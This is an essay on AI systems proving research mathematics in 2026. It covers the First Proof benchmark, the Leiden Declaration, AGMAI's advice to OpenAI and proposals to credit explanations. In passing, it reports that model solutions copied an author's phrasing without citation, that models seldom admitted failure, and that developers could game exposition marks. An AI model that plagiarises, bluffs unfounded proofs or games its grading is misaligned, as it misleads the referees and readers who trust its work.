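In *Mathematicians*, the topologist Michael Freedman (2026) advises mathematicians to let AI models teach them everything about a problem and to push the models until they are stuck. If a model simply solves the problem, he writes, the problem "was not hard enough", and people should concentrate on the hardest ones. He posted this on November 14, six days before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Learning from the models still seems good advice, but a problem's difficulty no longer reliably prevents AI from solving it first.

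### The companies or the technology

Litt agrees with the medallists about understanding and the danger, but he sees the technology itself as the main cause, rather than the companies' conduct. "The basic issue is not the labs' behavior, ethical or not," he writes. He therefore wants a plan that doesn't depend on AI's abilities disappearing.

His August talk contains good evidence for this. Four weeks before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, several colleagues had already told Litt that they no longer discussed unfinished work. They feared that anybody with access to a model could finish their projects, because models could nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Individuals were also using AI to write several short papers a day. A cheap tool and a profession that rewards papers are enough to cause these problems. One company's restraint might not achieve much either, since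 Litt reports that Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's recent results.

But people with the same technology can behave differently under different rewards. Structural genomics groups used the same X-ray methods as other laboratories but had less reason to race, and the quality of their work on the most important proteins suffered less. England and Scotland had similar health services, but their waiting times diverged when only England punished hospitals for missing targets. In AI mathematics, the specialists who worked on spanning trees and 3SUM simplified the AI's ideas before publishing them, while OpenAI's approach led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish papers they knew were badly written. So the companies' conduct affects how much harm the technology does, even if their conduct isn't the only cause.

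Some critics of the companies object to the solutions themselves. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI in a statement, writing "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reports that people widely mocked this line, and he imagines Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, who sent him pages of strange new identities. In many cases mathematicians had asked, by publishing lists of problems they wanted solved. Aaronson still thinks mathematicians and computer scientists should press the companies to behave better, and he is glad they increasingly do.

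The medallists write that the outcome depends largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because this treats mathematicians as spectators. Companies decide which problems their models work on and how to announce the results, but not what mathematicians teach, whom departments hire, or which new theorems people spend a year trying to understand.

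## Attempts to reward explanation as well as proof

In 2026, mathematicians tested or proposed several ways to reward good explanations. Some target AI companies, and others target the committees that hire and promote mathematicians. All of them need human judges, and people could learn to game them, as they did with counts of papers and citations.

### First Proof's first round

The First Proof project has gone further than the other attempts, because its organisers have already run their test three times. *First Proof* (2026) launched the project in February with a test of whether AI systems could solve research questions "without an expert in the loop". The organisers chose ten problems from their own research. Each had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared in print or online, so no model could have learned it in training. They published the problems, gave anybody a week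 to work on them, and then released their own solutions.

The organisers of this first round had no funding and no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases couldn't tell how much of the work AI had done. OpenAI says that for some problems people selected the best of a few attempts, and calls its process "not as clean as we would like". Someone who picks the best of several proofs contributes mathematical judgement, even if they write none of the proof.

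### The second batch

For the second round the organisers set up a foundation, ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts as referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how it worked:

1. Mathematicians offered problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September.
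2. They tried their problems on several public models, using a service that kept no data. This eliminated two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results.
3. The organisers gave ten problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work, and came from academic teams.
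4. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions. They knew the systems only by animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger.

A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, and two more got a solution that might work after major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, in metric geometry. One passing solution answered a question about a randomly disturbed equation that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks to solve. It impressed the referees with an approach the problem's contributors hadn't used.

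The referees commented on exposition and citations as well as correctness, but exposition and citations barely affected the result, so the systems got little reward for explaining their proofs well. The organisers told the referees that a comprehensible, correct solution must get at least "minor revisions", "however bad the exposition or citations". A badly written proof could therefore still pass if the referees managed to follow it.

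Referees repeatedly commented that solutions gave routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed the hardest ones, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". Richard Schwartz had contributed a problem that was a variant of his own theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Several solutions to it borrowed phrases, terminology, and the labels in diagrams and arguments from his earlier paper without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission.

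Experts often disagree even when they focus on correctness. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for AI graders. It excluded one system whose solutions were full of errors and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which were 16 of about 30. Experts would probably disagree at least as often about whether a proof is well explained.

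### Separate marks for explanation

The organisers changed the marking for the third batch in October. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately. An incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness.

Negative marks discourage bluffing. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A proof with probability p of being right then scores 2p − 1 on average, so a blank is better whenever p is below one half. If wrong proofs scored 0, submitting one would never lose marks, but a referee would still have to spend time finding the error. Models in earlier experiments had almost never reported failure, but First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

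*From Solvers to Research* gives the number of problems on which each system's average mark for correctness was at least 0.5.

| System | Developer | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | academic team, using models from three companies | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 |
| MerLean | academic team, using OpenAI models | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | 3 |
| Humanize | team using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

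The explanations were much weaker than the proofs. ProofCouncil, a harness that relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, got full marks for exposition on only four problems. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition. Referees thought that seven of ProofCouncil's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with four of Astra's, so a harness can apparently improve a model's citations. But ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, against $36 for Astra alone.

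A developer who wants high marks now has a reason to work on writing and citation. But the publicity still goes mainly to correctness, even in the organisers' own press release. They announced in its title that AI systems solved up to nine of ten problems, and listed the weak exposition last among the key findings. A company could quote the number of problems solved and leave out the other findings.

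The test is hard to game by memorising answers, because each batch uses new, unpublished problems. The exposition mark is easier to exploit, because First Proof publishes its referees' reports and a developer could use them to train a model to write in the style the referees prefer. Much of that would be real improvement, but a referee with several proofs to read may also reward polish that makes a hard step look as easy as a routine one, which Tao warns against. Exposition would be better tested by asking the referees questions about the proof after they had put it away.

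First Proof also tests only the proving part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. The problems are also unlikely to require a large new theory, because somebody has already solved each of them in a few pages.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given money to the foundation, which says it doesn't use companies' donations to pay its editors or directors. The donations carry no conditions, and the referees mark blind, so the companies have little opportunity to influence the scores. But they could stop giving if the results embarrassed them.

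### Promises and talks

The Leiden Declaration, which appeared on June 2, 2026, aims to change what authors do before anyone referees their work. Its 23 recommendations cover mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and by one count on the declaration's website, it had 4,487 signatories.

Tao discusses several of the recommendations to individual mathematicians. Authors should:

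- disclose their use of AI and other software in a separate section of the paper
- give precise references, and formal proofs where feasible, to help reviewers
- keep credit and responsibility with people
- look actively for the sources of ideas that AI supplied, and say so if they can't find them

Following these would deal with some of the First Proof referees' complaints, especially about missing citations. A formal proof would also leave a reviewer more time to consider whether the argument is clear. But the declaration depends on authors' honesty, and a reader usually can't tell whether a disclosure is complete. Tao most wants to avoid authors hiding their use of AI for fear of criticism. Disclosure could make this more common if colleagues think less of papers whose authors admit to using AI.

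The declaration asks governments for more public oversight of the AI industry. According to The Next Web, it also recommends public investment in computing as an alternative to companies' systems. Public computing would let mathematicians use AI without showing unfinished work to a company that might compete with them, though it wouldn't reward explanation directly.

Tao suggests a stricter rule, under which a result should be published only if its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit. He would consider a proof incomplete when no human can explain it, "even if it has been formally verified".

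A talk tests understanding better than a paper does, because the audience can ask why a step is necessary or what happens if an assumption is weakened. A speaker who has memorised an AI summary will probably struggle to answer. An author could use AI to prepare, but anyone who prepares well enough to answer unexpected questions from experts has largely understood the proof, so the test is unusually hard to game. It would be much easier to game if the talk were recorded and took no questions, or if the audience were friendly.

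The rule could also delay useful results. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as incomplete, even though it would confirm every theorem that assumes the hypothesis. Journals could wait for an explanation while a public registry published the certified theorem immediately. Tao's list of projects includes one such registry, Palomar, and *Mathematical Discourse*, a journal of peer-reviewed video talks.

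Companies can ignore the rule, however, because they don't need a journal to get attention for a proof.

### What the advisory group asked of AI companies

After the Fields medallists' declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent board and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

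AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the results it had announced on September 21. The group asked mathematicians for their views and got more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published eight days after the announcement, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that continue to do so.

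If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians normally do. If nobody understands it yet, the company should search the literature for related ideas and use its models to write a conventional paper with a friendly introduction. It should then pay for some of the work of understanding the result. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that companies don't direct the research that follows.

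OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. The table compares some of the group's requests with what Leech and colleagues found in the release.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | results on 372 problems from an internal model |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | about 4,000 problems tried in total |
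| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | both for only ten proofs |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |

OpenAI followed some of the advice but left out much of what would help people learn from the results, such as the prompts and summaries that could show which approaches had failed. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Not all of the papers were readable, as Dana Moshkovitz found with the one on the Unique Games Conjecture.

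In its statement condemning the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) also argues that OpenAI ignored the group's central request while using the group to make the release look legitimate, and it urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI did ignore the request to stop testing, in the sense that it published the results of such tests. But the group had also asked companies to release significant results "as soon as possible", and by September OpenAI already had more than 100. Keeping those secret would have left other mathematicians working on problems that a machine had already solved.

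The requests also conflict to some extent. Rewriting and formalising hundreds of papers takes time, and a company in a hurry can cite the request for speed to justify releasing papers before that work is done. The group anticipated this for formal proofs and allows a company to release a paper early if it states clearly how much of the proof it has formalised.

A company could technically meet other requests without helping anyone much. It could decide for itself which failed problems were of "comparable difficulty", or have a model add a friendly introduction to an unreadable proof. Paying outsiders to understand the results would be harder to fake. It would also make a large release more expensive for the company, which now leaves most of the work of understanding the results to mathematicians.

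The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) highlights the group's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. Equal access would reduce the companies' advantage in solving problems first. But individuals with powerful models can also produce papers faster than others can read them, so equal access wouldn't solve the shortage of explanations.

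### Credit for motivated explanations

If proofs are no longer a good proxy for understanding, mathematicians need another one. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. A motivated explanation shows how anyone would think of an idea. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics for a living, admits that the proposal could look self-serving. But he means it to cover explanations that would require deep expertise to appreciate, as well as popular work.

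A short proof that there are infinitely many primes shows the difference between proof and explanation. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list, because dividing by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1. This proves the theorem, but it doesn't seem to explain how anyone would think to add 1.

A motivated explanation could start with the goal, which is to find a number that none of the listed primes divides. Multiplying 2, 3 and 5 gives 30, which all three divide. None of them divides the next number, 31, because neighbouring numbers can't share a factor above 1. Any prime factor of a number made this way must be missing from the list. The number itself can be prime, as 31 is, but it needn't be. For example, multiplying the primes up to 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

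The explanation introduces the construction only after showing what problem it solves, and uses a wrong guess to reveal what the theorem needs. Sanderson thinks both features are typical of motivated explanations. A proof gives definitions first and must contain only true statements, while a motivated explanation can hold back definitions until the reader sees a need for them, and an imperfect idea may be a good starting point.

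Sanderson accepts that there "will never be Lean for motivated explanations". A judge can still ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from, which is a more definite question than whether the writing is good. The judge has to be careful, though, because a writer can make up a natural-sounding origin for almost any step. Sanderson likes a genre that Michael Nielsen calls "discovery fiction", which isn't presented as what really happened. An invented story can teach the idea well, but a convincing one might also hide an unresolved difficulty.

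The current rewards discourage exposition even among very successful mathematicians. Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which has expert introductions to more than two dozen fields. Sanderson quotes him as saying that Fields medallists feel freer to do slightly different things, and that he probably wouldn't have been offered the project without the medal. His account agrees with Borjas and Doran's finding that medallists explored more after winning. It also suggests that much good exposition never gets written, because most people who could write it still need credit for theorems.

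Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives university departments advice based on similar ideas. It records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October. They want hiring and promotion committees to credit people who turn a significant AI proof into readable mathematics, ask good new questions or maintain shared projects. Applicants could submit explanatory videos or other evidence that they can write for different audiences.

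Two of the recommendations would change the rewards for priority. Under one, departments would value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI had produced overlapping work. In Hill and Stein's model, more credit for coming second gives researchers less reason to rush. Under the other, a paper that uses a theorem would cite the account that most helps the reader, so someone who explained a proof well could earn citations that now go to whoever proved it first.

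Departments could undermine both reforms by counting articles and citations. If three explanatory articles were enough for promotion, applicants could have AI write them, and authors already know how to trade citations. Participants at the summit want deep mathematical expertise to remain central to hiring, which would require committees to read the explanations and question the people who wrote them. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that many of the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

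### AIM's problems and prizes

A small project called AIM (Colbrook, 2026) already rewards explanations directly. It is an open collection of problems in applied mathematics and related fields, each with a precise statement, its motivation and references. A companion website publishes papers and videos that explain the solutions. Anyone can contribute problems, partial results or corrections, with or without AI.

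AIM is also running a competition for explanatory papers and for videos of up to ten minutes. One strand is for people without a first degree, and the other is for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The organisers place the emphasis on accuracy, clarity and understanding "rather than on being first", so several people can explain the same solution and a late entry can beat an early one.

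Entrants could have AI do most of the work, and a judge who sees only a polished video may not notice. Short interviews with the finalists would help. The collection has the same weakness as the Erdős list. A company could use it as a benchmark for AI systems because it provides precise public statements with references, although Colbrook says it isn't meant as one.

### Expert time and adoption

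These reforms differ greatly in how much expert time they need, and most are still recommendations.

| Reform | Expert time | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof | 30 referees for two days a batch, plus the problem-setters' work | three rounds completed, another due in January 2027 |
| Leiden Declaration | extra care with disclosure and references in each paper | endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, but voluntary |
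| AGMAI's advice | nine unpaid advisers, then experts to work through the results | OpenAI followed it in part |
| Tao's talk rule | learning the proof, then giving a talk to experts | personal suggestion |
| Credit for explanations | writing them, and reading them for each hiring decision | recommended to departments by the Harvard summit |
| AIM | writing or filming entries, and judging them | entries close on January 1, 2027 |

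Refereeing the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch took about 60 expert-days, or roughly a day and a half each. At that rate, the 719 manuscripts left in OpenAI's October release would take about 1,100 days, or five years of one person's working time. The total would probably be higher, because First Proof limits solutions to 12 pages and some of OpenAI's papers are far longer. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, attempted all ten problems in the third batch for less than $4 each. Referees can therefore check a sample of AI proofs in detail, but not all of them.

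Tao's rule would instead require authors to understand a proof before asking anyone else to read it. That makes it more suitable for large numbers of papers, though a department would still have to find an audience able to ask good questions. Tao also suggests that journals could use AI to filter out papers with missing attribution or incoherent exposition and send the rest to human referees. Authors would soon learn to satisfy the filter, but that might be acceptable if it only decided which papers people read first.

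Nobody has yet measured whether any of these reforms leads to better explanations. First Proof found that the leading models cited earlier work substantially better in October than in June, but the models, the problems and the marking had all changed. If the organisers keep the same marking in January, they can at least see whether exposition improves as fast as correctness. A fairer comparison would be possible if some departments adopted the Harvard recommendations a few years before others. Researchers could then check whether mathematicians in the early departments wrote more explanations, and whether people elsewhere used them.
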